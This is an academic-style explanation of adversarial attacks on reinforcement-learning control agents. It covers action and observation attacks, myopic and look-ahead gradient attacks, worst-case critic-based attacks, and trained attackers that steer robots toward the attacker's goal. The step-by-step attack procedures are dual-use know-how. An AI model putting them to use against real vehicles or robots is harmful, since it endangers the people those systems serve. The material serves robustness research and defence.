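Consider an action attacker whose choices depend only on the current state and the victim's command. The next state then follows the altered transition rule P̃(s′ | s, a) from the formal definition of an action attack, and the expected reward changes in the same way:

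R̃(s, a) = Σ Pr(ã | s, a) · R(s, ã)

Both depend only on the state, which the victim sees, and on the command, which it chooses. So the victim still faces an ordinary Markov decision process, with the same states and actions but different dynamics. Every finite process of this kind with discounted rewards has an optimal policy that is deterministic and needs no memory. Ordinary training can look for such a policy if the attacker's rule stays the same. Under the +1 attack, the car would learn to command −1 in the middle of the lane.

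An attack on actions can leave the victim with no good policy. Under the +3 attack, a command of −2 becomes +1 and every other command becomes +2, so no policy can keep the car in its lane, even if the victim knows the changed dynamics perfectly.

The derivation also fails if the attacker's choices depend on something the victim can't see. For example, if the attacker can change only ten commands per minute, the number of changes it has left affects what the next command will do, but the victim doesn't know this number. The same problem arises if the attacker switches on and off at secret times. In both cases, part of the relevant state is hidden from the victim, even though the attacker hasn't altered its observations of the road.

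An observation attack hides the true state from the agent but leaves the environment's dynamics unchanged. Russo and Proutiere describe the result as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent receives an observation that depends on the state but may not reveal it. If the attacker shows χ(s) when the true state is s, the agent observes õ with probability 1 if õ = χ(s) and 0 otherwise.

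How much this hides depends on χ. If every reading is 0.2 metres too far left, each reading still corresponds to exactly one position, and a victim who knew about the shift could add 0.2 metres back. The frozen sensor gives the same reading everywhere, so the victim can't use the current reading to find the car's position. A victim with memory could still work out the position from the starting point and its own past commands, at least until a gust of wind pushed the car off course. In general, the best policy for a POMDP depends on past observations as well as the current one.

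Russo and Proutiere therefore tested policies with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. In MountainCar, their attack reduced the performance of policies without memory by 28.5 per cent and that of the recurrent policy by 16.8 per cent. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the reductions were closer, at 16.8 and 14.5 per cent. Memory seems to help, but they trained only one recurrent policy for each game, compared with three without memory.

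Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, say that a POMDP can't describe this situation. Russo and Proutiere disagree because they fix the attack first and then ask what the victim should do. Zhang and colleagues let the attacker choose the worst attack for whatever policy the victim adopts, so the link between states and observations changes with that policy, whereas in a POMDP it stays the same. Both groups are right about the case they consider, but a defender who doesn't know the attack in advance faces something closer to Zhang and colleagues' case.

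They call their model a state-adversarial Markov decision process. For each state s, it adds to the ordinary process the set B(s) of states that the attacker may show the victim in place of s. Zhang and colleagues use a problem with three states and two actions to show that some familiar facts about optimal policies no longer hold in this model. The discount factor is 0.99, and the attacker may show any state in place of any other. Without an attack, the best policy has an expected return of 100 from every state. The table gives expected returns under the worst attack on each policy.

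| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without an attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Choose at random between the actions | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always take the first action | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always take the second action | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |

The policy that is normally best earns nothing because the attacker can always show it a false state that leads it to take the wrong action. Every deterministic policy that responds to the state fails this way. False observations don't affect the random policy, which behaves the same in every state, so it still earns 50. Starting from state 1, it does better than any deterministic policy, which can't happen in an ordinary Markov decision process.

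But from states 2 and 3, always taking the first action is twice as good as choosing at random. Zhang and colleagues prove that under the worst attack, there may be no memoryless policy, random or not, that is best from every state. A defender then has to decide which starting states matter most. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), a follow-up to this work, found that policies with memory can be more robust.

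Ignoring the observations does not help against an attacker who alters actions. In the same three-state problem, an attacker who can swap the two actions could force the wrong action in every state and hold all four policies in the table to 0.

The two attacks also differ in how much computation it takes to find the best defence. McMahan and colleagues treat defence as a game in which the victim picks a policy and the attacker responds with the most damaging attack permitted. They show that finding even an approximately optimal policy is NP-hard when the attacker can change observations, so no known method solves every such problem in time that grows polynomially with its size. If the attacker can change actions but not observations, and the victim sees the full state, the victim can find an optimal policy in polynomial time.

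For an episode of fixed length and an attacker who wants the lowest possible return, the calculation runs backwards from the last step:

Vₜ(s) = max over a of min over ã in B(s, a) of [ R(s, ã) + E Vₜ₊₁(s′) ]

B(s, a) is the set of actions the attacker may substitute for the command a in state s. The victim works out the most harmful substitution for each command, then picks the command whose worst substitution does the least harm. It doesn't need to randomise, because the attacker sees the command before changing it.

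When an attacker changes only the victim's actions, the victim still knows which state it is in and can solve the problem for each state separately. If its observations may be false, several true states may produce the same observation, and the victim must make one choice for all of them. That choice also affects which false observations the attacker will use in other states, so the victim can no longer treat the states one by one.

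These results concern the hardest cases, so action attacks may still be hard to defend against in practice. "Polynomial" here means polynomial in the number of states, and a car that sees the road through a camera has far too many states to list. Even the best policy may perform poorly, as it does under the +3 attack.

### What remains in the victim's memory

Once either attack stops, a policy without memory drives as well as before from wherever the car has ended up. A recurrent policy may not, because it keeps an internal state hₜ, which it updates from the previous internal state and the new observation:

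hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, oₜ)

The policy then chooses its action from hₜ. A false observation changes hₜ, and since hₜ₊₁ depends on hₜ, the error can last after the observations are correct again. If the policy instead takes only a fixed window as input, such as the last four frames, a false frame is gone from its input after four steps.

*ARB4WM* (2026) tests this on world-model agents, which learn to predict how their surroundings will change and keep a running estimate of the current state. Attacks early in an episode affected the agents' decisions even after the attacks stopped. Attacking every second frame still did substantial damage, so one true frame between two false ones wasn't enough to fully restore the estimate. True frames partly restored it when they arrived often enough.

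Some of this lasting damage may not come from memory. A robot that falls over early in an episode will do badly for the rest of it, even if its estimate of the state is correct. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, raises the related question of how much of the harm comes from the corrupted estimate and how much from other parts of the agent that use the false observation. One way to find out would be to give the agent an uncorrupted memory when the attack ends, while leaving the robot where it is. The survey also distinguishes between an attack corrupting the current estimate and later updates keeping the error. One study it describes compared a recurrent agent with an agent that uses a fixed window of observations, and the two behaved differently once the attacker's trigger was gone.

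Altered actions can also leave errors in a policy's memory in two situations. In the first, the policy uses its own past commands to estimate the state, and the error lasts only until observations reveal what the altered action did. Suppose fog blocks the car's camera for ten steps, so the policy estimates the car's position from its commands. If an attacker changes one command from 0 to +1, the estimate is wrong by 0.2 metres until the fog clears. With a working camera, the next image would correct the estimate.

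In the second situation, the policy uses past observations to work out how the car responds to steering. Suppose it compares how far the car moved in the last step with how far the command should have moved it, and treats the difference as a drift that will continue. When an attacker starts adding +1 to every command, the car moves 0.2 metres to the right. The policy infers a drift of +1 and commands −2, one unit to return to the middle and one to cancel the drift. After that, it commands −1 and the car stays in the middle, so this policy does better than the one without memory.

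When the attacker stops, the policy still compensates for the drift and commands −1 once more. The command now takes effect unchanged, and the car moves 0.2 metres to the left before the policy corrects its estimate. This happens even though every observation was true, because the policy estimated the drift from steps when the attack was still active. A policy that averaged the drift over the last ten steps would stay to the left for several steps, and an attacker who knew this could choose when to stop as well as when to start.

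## Computing the most damaging change with full access to the agent

An attacker with a limited budget for changing actions has to decide how to allocate it. One degree of steering in a sharp bend may do more harm than three degrees on a straight road. An attacker who has the victim's trained network and can run the environment in which it trained can estimate such differences before acting. In 2019, Lee and colleagues described two ways of doing this, the myopic attack and the look-ahead attack. Both assume this access, the ability to change the victim's commands, and a victim with no active defence.

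### The myopic attack

The myopic attack treats each step as a separate problem. At step t, the attacker looks for the change δₜ that solves

minimise R(sₜ, aₜ + δₜ) + Σ R(sⱼ, aⱼ) over all later steps j

subject to ‖δₜ‖ ≤ b

where b is the budget for one step. The attacker is myopic because it assumes that it will leave every later command alone. It therefore never saves budget for a better moment or makes a change now to prepare for another one later.

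Lee and colleagues solve this problem with projected gradient descent:

1. Compute the gradient of the estimated reward with respect to the action, which gives the rate at which the estimate rises as each part of the command increases.
2. Take a step of size η in the opposite direction, to â = a − η∇R(s, a).
3. Work out the change δ = â − a. If it exceeds the budget, replace it with the nearest change that doesn't. This is the projection.
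4. Send a + δ to the actuator in place of a.

The attacker can repeat the first two steps several times before projecting. Huang and colleagues used a similar method on game screens, except that they backpropagated the gradient through the policy network to the pixels.

When a command has several parts, the projection also determines which of them change. Suppose a spacecraft has a vertical and a sideways thruster, the gradient step changes their commands by 0.9 and 0.3, and b is 0.6. With the ℓ₂ norm, the ordinary straight-line length, the attacker shrinks both changes by the same factor, to 0.57 and 0.19. With the ℓ₁ norm, the attacker subtracts 0.3 from each, which leaves a change of 0.6 for the vertical thruster and none for the sideways one.

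### The look-ahead attack

The look-ahead attacker has a total budget B for a window of H steps and can divide it unevenly. It looks for a whole series of changes:

minimise Σ R(sⱼ, aⱼ + δⱼ) over the next H steps + Σ R(sⱼ, aⱼ) over the steps after that

subject to a combined size of all H changes of at most B

One norm measures the change within each step, and a second combines the sizes across steps. Before each real step, the attacker does the following:

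1. It puts a copy of the victim and its environment into the current state.
2. It runs the copy to the end of the window and computes a desired change at each simulated step, using the same gradient as the myopic attack.
3. It reduces the sizes of these changes until they fit the budget.
4. It applies the first change to the victim's real command.
5. It subtracts the size of that change from B, shortens the window by one step and plans again.

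At the end of the window, the attacker starts a new one with a full budget.

Suppose the desired changes to a car's steering over five steps are 4, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 degrees, and B is 5. The changes add up to 7, which exceeds B by 2. With the ℓ₁ norm across steps, the attacker subtracts 0.4 from each and gets 3.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1. A myopic attacker with the same total can change the steering by at most 1 degree per step, so its changes are 1, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. It has 1 degree left over but can't use it at the first step, where the desired change is largest.

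After the first step, the look-ahead attacker has 1.4 degrees left. The car has moved, so the desired changes may be different. If they are now 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the attacker has to subtract 1.6 from each, setting any change smaller than 1.6 to zero. This leaves 1.4, 0, 0 and 0, so the attacker spends all 1.4 degrees on the next step.

With the ℓ₂ norm across steps, the attacker instead multiplies every change by the same factor. The difference is clearest with a small budget. If B is 3, the ℓ₁ plan for the original five changes is 3, 0, 0, 0 and 0, while the ℓ₂ plan is about 2.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.35 and 0.35. The ℓ₂ plan adds up to 4.9, which can exceed B because the ℓ₂ norm is the square root of the sum of squares. But the attacker can't carry out the whole plan, because it subtracts the full size of each executed change from B. The executed changes in one window therefore add up to at most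 B under both norms.

The look-ahead attack doesn't account for how its changes would alter the victim's later path. In Lee and colleagues' pseudocode, the simulated victim moves on with its unaltered command after each step, so the attacker plans its changes along the path the victim would take without an attack. The attacker can anticipate a sensitive moment and save budget for it, but doesn't work out how one change could make the next more harmful. Replanning at every step helps, because each simulation starts from the victim's real position.

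Replanning is also slow. Lee and colleagues brought the copy into the current state by replaying every action since the start of the episode. An episode of 1,000 steps requires about half a million replayed steps, and replaying works only if the simulator gives the same results each time. They suggest letting the attacker read the current state directly instead. An attacker targeting a real car would have to measure the state and rely on a simulator that only approximates the road.

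### Estimating the reward

Both attacks require an estimate of how the return depends on the action. Lee and colleagues use the victim's own critic for agents that choose actions by their estimated value. For agents that train a policy directly, they use the probability that the policy gives to each action, assuming that a probable action brings a high reward. The attacker then moves the command towards less probable actions.

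But an improbable action isn't necessarily bad. Suppose a car can pass an obstacle equally well on either side and has learned to pass on the left. Its policy might assign 98 per cent probability to steering left and 1 per cent each to steering right and going straight. Steering right is harmless and going straight causes a crash, but they have the same probability. Training makes good actions more probable, but it doesn't make the probabilities of the other actions reflect how bad they are.

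For continuous commands, the problem is worse. Lee and colleagues used agents trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm that trains the policy directly. Such a policy usually draws its command from a normal distribution with mean μ and spread σ:

p(a) ∝ exp(−(a − μ)² / 2σ²)

This curve is symmetric, so a command two degrees left of the mean is as improbable as one two degrees right, even if there is a cliff on the left and a meadow on the right. The gradient is zero at the mean and points back towards it everywhere else. The attacker moves against the gradient, and so pushes the command further in whichever direction the random draw took it.

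In many PPO implementations, σ is also the same in every state. The size of the gradient then depends only on the draw and doesn't show which moments are dangerous. If Lee and colleagues' agents were of this type, the look-ahead attack can't have outperformed the myopic one by recognising such moments, but it may have done so by making larger changes at fewer steps. We can't tell from their experiments, because their random baseline spreads its changes evenly over time. A baseline that made a few large changes at random moments would have been a useful comparison.

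A critic is a better guide, because it estimates the return itself. Lee and colleagues' value-based agents used double DQN with normalised advantage functions, which extend it to continuous commands by modelling a command's value as a quadratic function that peaks at the agent's preferred command. This model is also symmetric, so it can't distinguish a harmful change from a harmless one of the same size in the opposite direction either. But how steeply the value falls depends on the state, so an attacker can still find the moments and the parts of the command where a change does the most damage. The critic may be wrong, though, about commands that the agent rarely tried in training.

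### What the convergence theorem requires

Lee and colleagues support their method with a theorem about gradient descent with noisy gradients from *Escaping From Saddle Points* (Ge and colleagues, 2015). Lee and colleagues treat the difference between the true reward and its estimate as the noise. If the theorem applies, an attacker who follows the estimate will, with high probability, end up close to a local minimum of the true objective.

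In their version, the noise must be independent from one step to the next, average to zero, have the same variance in every direction and stay within a fixed bound. The objective must be bounded and smooth, meaning here that neither its values nor its slopes change too abruptly. Lee and colleagues write that restricting the network's design might justify assuming smoothness, but that independence is hard to verify. They therefore can't say whether the theorem holds for a particular agent.

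A trained critic is a fixed function, so it makes the same error every time the attacker queries it with the same state and action. If it overestimates the danger of turning left, more gradient steps probably won't average out the error.

The original theorem also requires a property called "strict saddle", which Lee and colleagues leave out. A saddle point is flat but isn't a minimum, like the middle of a mountain pass. The property requires, roughly, that the surface curves downwards in some direction at every such point, so that noise can push the search away from the point. Their version also assumes a constraint in the form of an equation, whereas an attack budget is an upper limit.

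Even if every condition held, the attacker would reach only a local minimum, which may be far from the worst possible change. The theorem is best read as a reason to expect the method to work, and experiments provide the evidence that it does.

### What the experiments found

Lee and colleagues tested the attacks on five simulated tasks with continuous commands. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft has to land using a vertical and a sideways thruster. Bipedal Walker has a two-legged robot with four joints. The other three tasks, Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Walker, run in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The researchers attacked PPO agents in all five tasks and double-DQN agents in Lunar Lander and Bipedal Walker. As a baseline, they added random changes within the myopic attacker's budget at every step.

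The main comparison used the PPO agent in Lunar Lander, with total budgets of 3, 4 and 5 and windows of 5 and 10 steps. Lee and colleagues set the myopic attack's per-step budget to b = B/H so that it had the same total as the look-ahead attack. With B = 3 and H = 5, only the look-ahead attack reduced the agent's return. With B = 5, the myopic attack had a visible effect, but the look-ahead attack did much more damage. Spreading the same budget over 10 steps instead of 5 generally weakened the attacks.

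Ten episodes per setting is a small sample for a task whose returns vary between landings. However, the look-ahead attack was also generally stronger for the other six combinations of agent and task, so the ranking is unlikely to be due to chance.

These budgets are large. Each thruster command ranges from −1 to 1, so a look-ahead attacker with a budget of 3 can use 2 to move one thruster from one end of its range to the other in a single step and still have 1 left. The myopic attacker can change the command by only 0.6 per step. This difference helps explain why only the look-ahead attack worked at the lowest budget.

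In the main comparison, the look-ahead attack's lead over the myopic attack grew as the budget B rose from 3 to 5. But when Lee and colleagues tested a wider range of budgets, the lead shrank at higher budgets, and with a window of five steps the myopic attack eventually did as much damage. Once a thruster is fully on or off, a larger change to its command has no further effect, so rationing the budget is only worthwhile when it is scarce.

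The damage also depended on the norm used across steps. It was greater with the ℓ₂ norm than with the ℓ₁ norm, probably because the ℓ₂ attack left the agent less time to correct its course. With the ℓ₁ norm, the attacker usually made a few strong changes and left the agent alone in between. In Lunar Lander, these changes tended to switch off the vertical thruster, but the agent could often fire it again in time to avoid a crash. With the ℓ₂ norm, the attacker interfered more continuously, and the agent drifted into positions from which it couldn't recover.

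Most of the attack in Lunar Lander targeted the vertical thruster. With B = 4 and H = 5, this was true in all but one of the PPO agent's episodes. In one of these episodes, the attacker stopped changing the sideways thruster after about 270 steps, once the craft had landed, and used the vertical thruster to lift it off again. The craft then hovered and burned fuel until the episode ended. The attack on the double-DQN agent also concentrated on the vertical thruster, and in Bipedal Walker the attack targeted the left hip most.

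Lee and colleagues propose using the attack to find an agent's vulnerable actuators. But for a PPO agent, the attack mainly changes the parts of the command about which the policy is most certain, because the probability falls fastest there. Errors in those parts may not do the most harm. The similar result for the double-DQN agent makes the vertical thruster a more credible weak point. A direct test would apply the same attack budget to each actuator alone and compare the losses.

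The attack harmed the double-DQN agents more than the PPO agents. Lee and colleagues suspect that PPO agents learn to tolerate disturbances because they choose their actions partly at random during training. The difference may instead come from how the attack chooses its changes, since the critic is a better guide to harmful changes than the probability of an action.

A low return is also an imperfect measure of harm. The attack on the double-DQN agent made the lander crash, which ended the episode before many penalties built up. Against the PPO agent, the attacker kept the thrusters firing and the penalties kept accumulating. An attacker who minimises the return may therefore waste fuel for several minutes rather than destroy the spacecraft. Causing a crash reliably would require a targeted attack.

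Wu and colleagues call this form of attack "covert", but Lee and colleagues did not study whether anyone would notice it and left a measure of detectability to future work. A lander that takes off again and hovers is easy to notice, and so is a thruster that suddenly jumps to full power. In *ASGARD*, Salehi and Pattabiraman (2026) consider a stealthier attacker who adds small biases to a drone's commands so that it gradually drifts off course. This attacker gives up the large, well-timed changes that the look-ahead attack can make.

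### Planning for an attack that continues

In their April 2020 AAAI paper, Lee and colleagues mentioned training a second reinforcement-learning agent as the attacker, but decided against it because it takes more computation. Later researchers took this approach, which produces stronger attacks because it doesn't assume that the attacker will leave the victim alone afterwards.

The model car from earlier moves 0.2 metres to the side per unit of steering and can steer back by up to 2 units. The attacker may add up to 3 units in either direction, but the wheels never turn by more than 2. On the right, a wide gravel verge begins 0.3 metres from the middle, and the car loses 1 point for each step it spends there. On the left, the road extends 1 metre from the middle to a cliff, and the car loses 100 points if it goes over.

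An attacker who uses the ordinary Q-function will push the car right, onto the gravel, because the car loses a point there immediately, whereas it loses nothing from a push to the left if it can steer straight back. Over 20 steps, the car loses 20 points. An attacker who plans to keep attacking will push left. The car loses nothing for four steps, while it is still on the road, but on the fifth it goes over the cliff. Lee and colleagues' look-ahead attack has the same weakness as the ordinary Q-function, because its simulated car follows unaltered commands and so never gets near the cliff.

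Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, show how to compute the better attack. From the attacker's side, a victim with a fixed policy is just part of the environment. The attacker therefore faces an ordinary Markov decision process with four parts:

- The states are the same as the victim's.
- The attacker's actions are the possible changes δ, with each part between −ε and ε.
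- The next state follows from the victim's command plus δ.
- The attacker's reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed.

Any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can look for the best attack in this process, but it may need a great many trial runs. Nie and colleagues instead train a critic that estimates the victim's return under the worst attack. It obeys a modified Bellman equation:

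Q_adv(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ min over δ of E Q_adv(s′, a′ + δ) ]

The outer average is over the next states s′ and the inner one over the victim's possible commands a′. The equation differs from the ordinary one only in its minimum, which represents an attacker who will also make the most harmful change at every later step. Nie and colleagues prove that applying the equation repeatedly leads to the correct values, because each round reduces the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. With γ = 0.99, the largest error is below 1 per cent of its initial size after 500 rounds.

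At each step, the attacker uses this critic to find the change δ that gives the lowest Q_adv(s, a + δ). The proof assumes exact calculations, but in practice a neural network estimates Q_adv and the attacker searches for δ with 30 gradient steps, so the true worst case may be worse than the attack found. The equation also assumes that the attacker chooses δ before the victim draws its command. If the policy is random, an attacker who sees the command first can do at least as well.

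Nie and colleagues compared this worst-case attack with three others. Two change each part of the command at random, one by any amount up to ε and the other by exactly ε. The third picks the change with the lowest ordinary Q-value, much like the myopic attack. Nie and colleagues trained a new critic for every victim, so the attacks on PPO agents didn't have to use probability as a substitute for value. The table gives average returns for victims that had no special training against attacks. They were trained with PPO or with TD3, an actor-critic algorithm whose policies are deterministic. Each part of a command runs from −1 to 1, and ε is 0.15 in Ant, a four-legged robot task, and 0.2 in the other tasks.

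| Task and training | No attack | Random, up to ε | Random, exactly ε | Lowest ordinary Q | Worst-case attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, PPO | 2964 | 2429 | 1876 | 540 | −114 |
| Ant, TD3 | 5548 | 5447 | 4656 | 3435 | 719 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 4324 | 4283 | 3992 | 2511 | 1319 |
| Walker2d, TD3 | 3953 | 3925 | 3581 | 1938 | 740 |
| Hopper, PPO | 3180 | 2916 | 2713 | 1551 | 1473 |
| Hopper, TD3 | 3155 | 2145 | 2134 | 1110 | 621 |
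| HalfCheetah, TD3 | 9745 | 8985 | 7661 | 5984 | 2941 |

Testing an agent with random changes to its actions can make it look safe when it is vulnerable to attack. The TD3 agent in Walker2d lost less than 1 per cent of its return to random changes of up to 0.2, but 81 per cent to the worst-case attack with the same limit. Even when Nie and colleagues doubled the limit on random changes to 0.4, the agent lost only 12 per cent, whereas a worst-case attack limited to 0.1 reduced its return by 37 per cent.

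The worst-case attack did more damage than the one based on the ordinary Q-function in all seven rows, so planning for a continued attack helps, though by varying amounts. For the PPO agent in Hopper, the difference was only 78 points, less than the standard error of either figure. Hopper is a one-legged robot, and the difference may be small because a few bad pushes are enough to make it fall, which leaves little to plan for.

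Nie and colleagues did not test Lee and colleagues' look-ahead attack, so these results don't show how the worst-case attack compares with it. The worst-case attacker may make a change of up to ε at every step, so it never has to save any for later. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that this constant limit is a simplification. The same method could handle a total budget if the state included the amount the attacker has left. The attacker knows that amount, so it would still face an ordinary Markov decision process. The critic would then have to learn the value of saving as well as the value of each change.

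*Keep on Going* (2025) trains an attacker that also learns when to act. The victim is a policy that controls a humanoid robot, and the attacker can alter its observations and actions a limited number of times. Each attack incurs a penalty, so the attacker learns to wait for the states in which interference does the most harm. Wu and colleagues describe a method by Luo and colleagues that looks for strong attacks without access to the victim's network, by searching through possible changes to continuous commands.

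## How much the attacker must know

The myopic and look-ahead attacks use the victim's network, but other attacks work without it. "Knowledge of the victim" covers several kinds of access, and an attacker may have some without the others:

- writing to the command channel
- reading the victim's commands before they take effect
- reading the victim's observations, or measuring the state directly
- running a copy of the environment, such as the simulator in which the victim trained
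- running a copy of the victim without seeing inside it
- holding the weights of its policy
- holding its critic
- seeing its reward

An attacker who copies the software from a finished self-driving car may get a policy but no critic, because an actor-critic agent needs its critic only during training. A DQN has no separate policy, so copying it also copies the value estimates. The reward may also be unavailable, since a trained agent can drive without it.

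The only access that all the attacks in the table share is the ability to write to the command channel. The last row covers attacks on agents that are still learning: Liu and Lai's, and a version for continuous commands called LCBT. LCBT comes from *Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, by Luo and colleagues.

| Attack | Reads commands | Reads observations or state | Copy of the environment | Access to the victim | Reward |
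|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random or constant changes | No | No | No | None | None |
| Myopic (Lee and colleagues, 2019) | Yes | Yes | No | Weights of policy or critic | None |
| Look-ahead (Lee and colleagues, 2019) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weights of policy or critic | None |
| Worst-case (Nie and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Working copy | Victim's |
| Trained attacker, full version (Lee and colleagues, 2020) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Working copy | Attacker's own |
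| Trained attacker, commands only (Lee and colleagues, 2020) | Yes | Only distance to the attacker's goal | Yes | Working copy | Attacker's own |
| Attacks on learners (Liu and Lai; Luo and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No | None | Victim's |

### What the knowledge is for

To choose a harmful change, an attacker has to predict what the altered action will do in the environment and how the victim will respond. Knowing the victim's network weights helps only with the second prediction, which the attacker can also make in other ways. The damage depends on the victim's commands, so if two networks give the same commands in every state, the same attack does the most damage to both, even if their weights differ.

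An action attacker also has less to predict than an observation attacker. An observation attacker has to know what the victim will command when it sees a false image before showing it that image. An action attacker can read the real command before changing it, so it only has to predict later commands. An action attacker that can replace any command with any other doesn't have to predict the victim at all, because it is driving the car itself. It needs to know only how the car and the road behave.

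How much an attacker gains from knowing the victim's policy depends on the size of the attacker's budget. No policy can keep the model car in its lane when an attacker adds 3 to every command, so that attacker doesn't need to know the policy. An attacker limited to 1 unit can't push the car out of its lane even if it knows the policy's weights.

The attacker who adds 3 units needs to know something about the environment. If there is a cliff on the left and a gravel verge on the right, the attacker has to know which side the cliff is on and whether a positive number turns the wheels left or right. Getting just one of these wrong puts the car on the gravel.

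Researchers usually represent an uninformed attacker as one who makes random changes, which can understate what such an attacker could do. If the attacker randomly adds +3 or −3 to the model car's steering, the changes partly cancel out and the car takes 32 steps on average to leave the lane. The car leaves in five steps if the attacker always adds +3, which requires knowing no more about the victim.

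Nie and colleagues found random changes far less harmful than their worst-case attack, but they did not test a constant push. A constant push might be less harmful to a walking robot than to the model car, because a push that unbalances the robot in one phase of its stride may be harmless in another.

An attacker can also learn when to interfere without learning which change does the most harm. In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025) train a switch that, in each state, either lets the victim act or replaces its command with a random one. It is trained to minimise the victim's return while replacing commands in only a limited number of states, so it learns which states are critical, meaning those where a random command greatly reduces that return. Jiang and colleagues use these states to train a rival agent that obstructs the victim, but an action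 attacker could use the switch directly.

### The attacker's own decision process

A fixed victim and its environment together form a new Markov decision process for the attacker. Nie and colleagues' worst-case attack already relies on this. If the attacker sees each command before changing it, the state of the new process consists of the environment's state s and the victim's command a. When the attacker adds δ, the next pair follows with probability

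Pr(s′, a′ | s, a, δ) = P(s′ | s, a + δ) · π(a′ | s′)

The first factor is the environment's response to the altered action, and the second is the victim's next command. The attacker sets the reward to suit its aim.

McMahan and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for such a process is also an optimal attack on the victim. The attacker doesn't need to randomise and only has to track what has happened within the current step. It can therefore do all the difficult computation in advance and simply follow its policy during the attack.

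The victim's weights affect this process only through π(a′ | s′). An attacker who can run the victim in its environment doesn't need a formula for π, because it can try changes, record what follows, and apply reinforcement learning to the records. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues made a similar argument in *Adversarial Policies* (2019) about attackers who control the victim's opponent in a game. Even an attacker who knows the rules of the game perfectly doesn't know the dynamics of its own decision process, because they depend on the victim's unknown policy, so it has to learn by trial and error.

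The result requires the victim to stay fixed and the attacker to see the full state, including any memory the victim has. An attacker who sees less faces a partially observable process, in which the best attack may depend on past observations.

### Steering a victim by watching its commands

In their 2020 study, Lee and colleagues trained attackers of this kind to steer a victim to a place of the attacker's choosing. The victim's own network is of little help with this because it encodes which commands lead to the victim's goal, not the attacker's.

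In Lee and colleagues' first task, Point-Goal, a simple robot drives forwards or backwards and turns. In Car-Goal, the robot has two independently driven wheels and a third that rolls freely, which makes it harder to control. The victim receives position and velocity readings, as well as lidar readings that show where its goal is. Each of its two commands ranges from −1 to 1. Lee and colleagues added a second goal to each task for the attacker and trained five victims and their attackers with PPO, for five million steps each.

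At each step, the attacker adds a change to the victim's command. The attacker's reward is how much closer the victim has moved to the attacker's goal, plus 1 if the victim reaches that goal and minus 1 if the victim is at its own goal.

One version of the attacker received the victim's observations and commands and the distance to the attacker's goal, while the other received all of these except the observations. Lee and colleagues tested each version for ten episodes of 1,000 steps and drew a new pair of goals whenever the victim reached either one. The table gives the average number of times per episode that the victim reached each goal, when the two goals were at least 0.5 apart.

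| Task | What the attacker saw | Attacker's goal | Victim's goal | Attackers that learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Goal | Commands and distance | 11.12 ± 4.52 | 0.78 ± 1.08 | 4 of 5 |
| Point-Goal | Victim's observations as well | 6.22 ± 5.29 | 2.66 ± 2.90 | 2 of 5 |
| Car-Goal | Commands and distance | 5.46 ± 5.53 | 4.74 ± 4.40 | 2 of 5 |
| Car-Goal | Victim's observations as well | 1.46 ± 1.90 | 3.62 ± 3.36 | 1 of 5 |

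The successful attackers had almost complete control over their victims. Lee and colleagues ran a separate test on five victims they had picked because they were vulnerable. Without an attack, these victims reached their own goal 11.5 times per episode. Under attack, they reached it about once and reached the attacker's goal 10.8 times. Moving the two goals further apart made little difference. In Point-Goal, the attackers that saw only commands and distance reached their goal 11.30 times when the two goals were at least 1.5 apart.

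Surprisingly, attackers did better when they saw less. Lee and colleagues suggest that the victim's commands already contain enough information and that its observations only add noise to the attacker's training. The first claim is plausible, because a victim turning left suggests that its goal is on the left.

However, extra information can't weaken the best possible attack, because the attacker can ignore it. The result must come from how well the attackers trained, and the number of failed runs supports this. If the attackers that failed to learn in Point-Goal never reached their goal, the successful ones averaged 13.9 visits per episode when given only commands and distance, and 15.6 when also given the victim's observations. The extra observations may have made training more likely to fail without making the successful attackers any worse.

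Even that is uncertain with only five runs of each kind. If the extra observations made no difference and six of the ten Point-Goal attackers would have learned either way, chance would put four or more of them in the commands-only group 26 per cent of the time. The same calculation for Car-Goal gives 50 per cent. The one successful Car-Goal attacker with full information averaged at most 7.3 visits, while the two successful ones without it averaged up to 13.7. This fits Lee and colleagues' explanation, but one run can't establish it. The Car-Goal victims also reached their own goal slightly less often under the fully informed attackers, so which kind of attacker does better depends on the attacker's aim.

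The victim's behaviour matters too. Among a further 15 victims in Car-Goal, those that often gave commands of exactly −1 or 1 were harder to steer. Lee and colleagues conclude that such victims are naturally more robust, but the reason may instead be that their commands reveal less to the attacker. If both commands are always at a limit, there are only four combinations, whereas a victim that makes finer adjustments also reveals how sharp a turn it has commanded. Lee and colleagues used only the less informed attackers in this comparison, so it can't separate the two explanations. Training fully informed attackers against the same victims would help.

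These "commands only" attackers also knew the distance to their goal, which is information about where the victim is. A real attacker would need a camera or tracking device to measure that distance.

Lee and colleagues assume that the attacker has a working copy of the trained victim and its environment, or a substitute for them. The attacker has to run the copy for five million steps but doesn't need to see its internals. Running that many steps on the real victim, at ten commands per second, would take almost six days of constant interference. Lee and colleagues expect that the attacker would have to train again if the victim's owner retrained it significantly, though they did not test this.

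### Learning during the victim's own training

LCBT doesn't need a copy because it attacks a victim that is still training and learns from the same experience. Luo and colleagues' attacker starts without knowing the environment, the victim's network or its learning algorithm. It sees only the states, commands and rewards as they occur. It aims to teach the victim a target policy, or one whose commands stay within a set distance of the target's.

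As in Liu and Lai's attack, the attacker leaves acceptable commands alone and replaces the others with the worst action available. With five steering values, it can keep a separate estimate for each. With a continuous steering angle, it has to search:

1. It divides the range of angles into two halves and picks one angle to represent each.
2. When the victim commands something unacceptable, the attacker chooses the half that could plausibly be worse and substitutes its representative angle.
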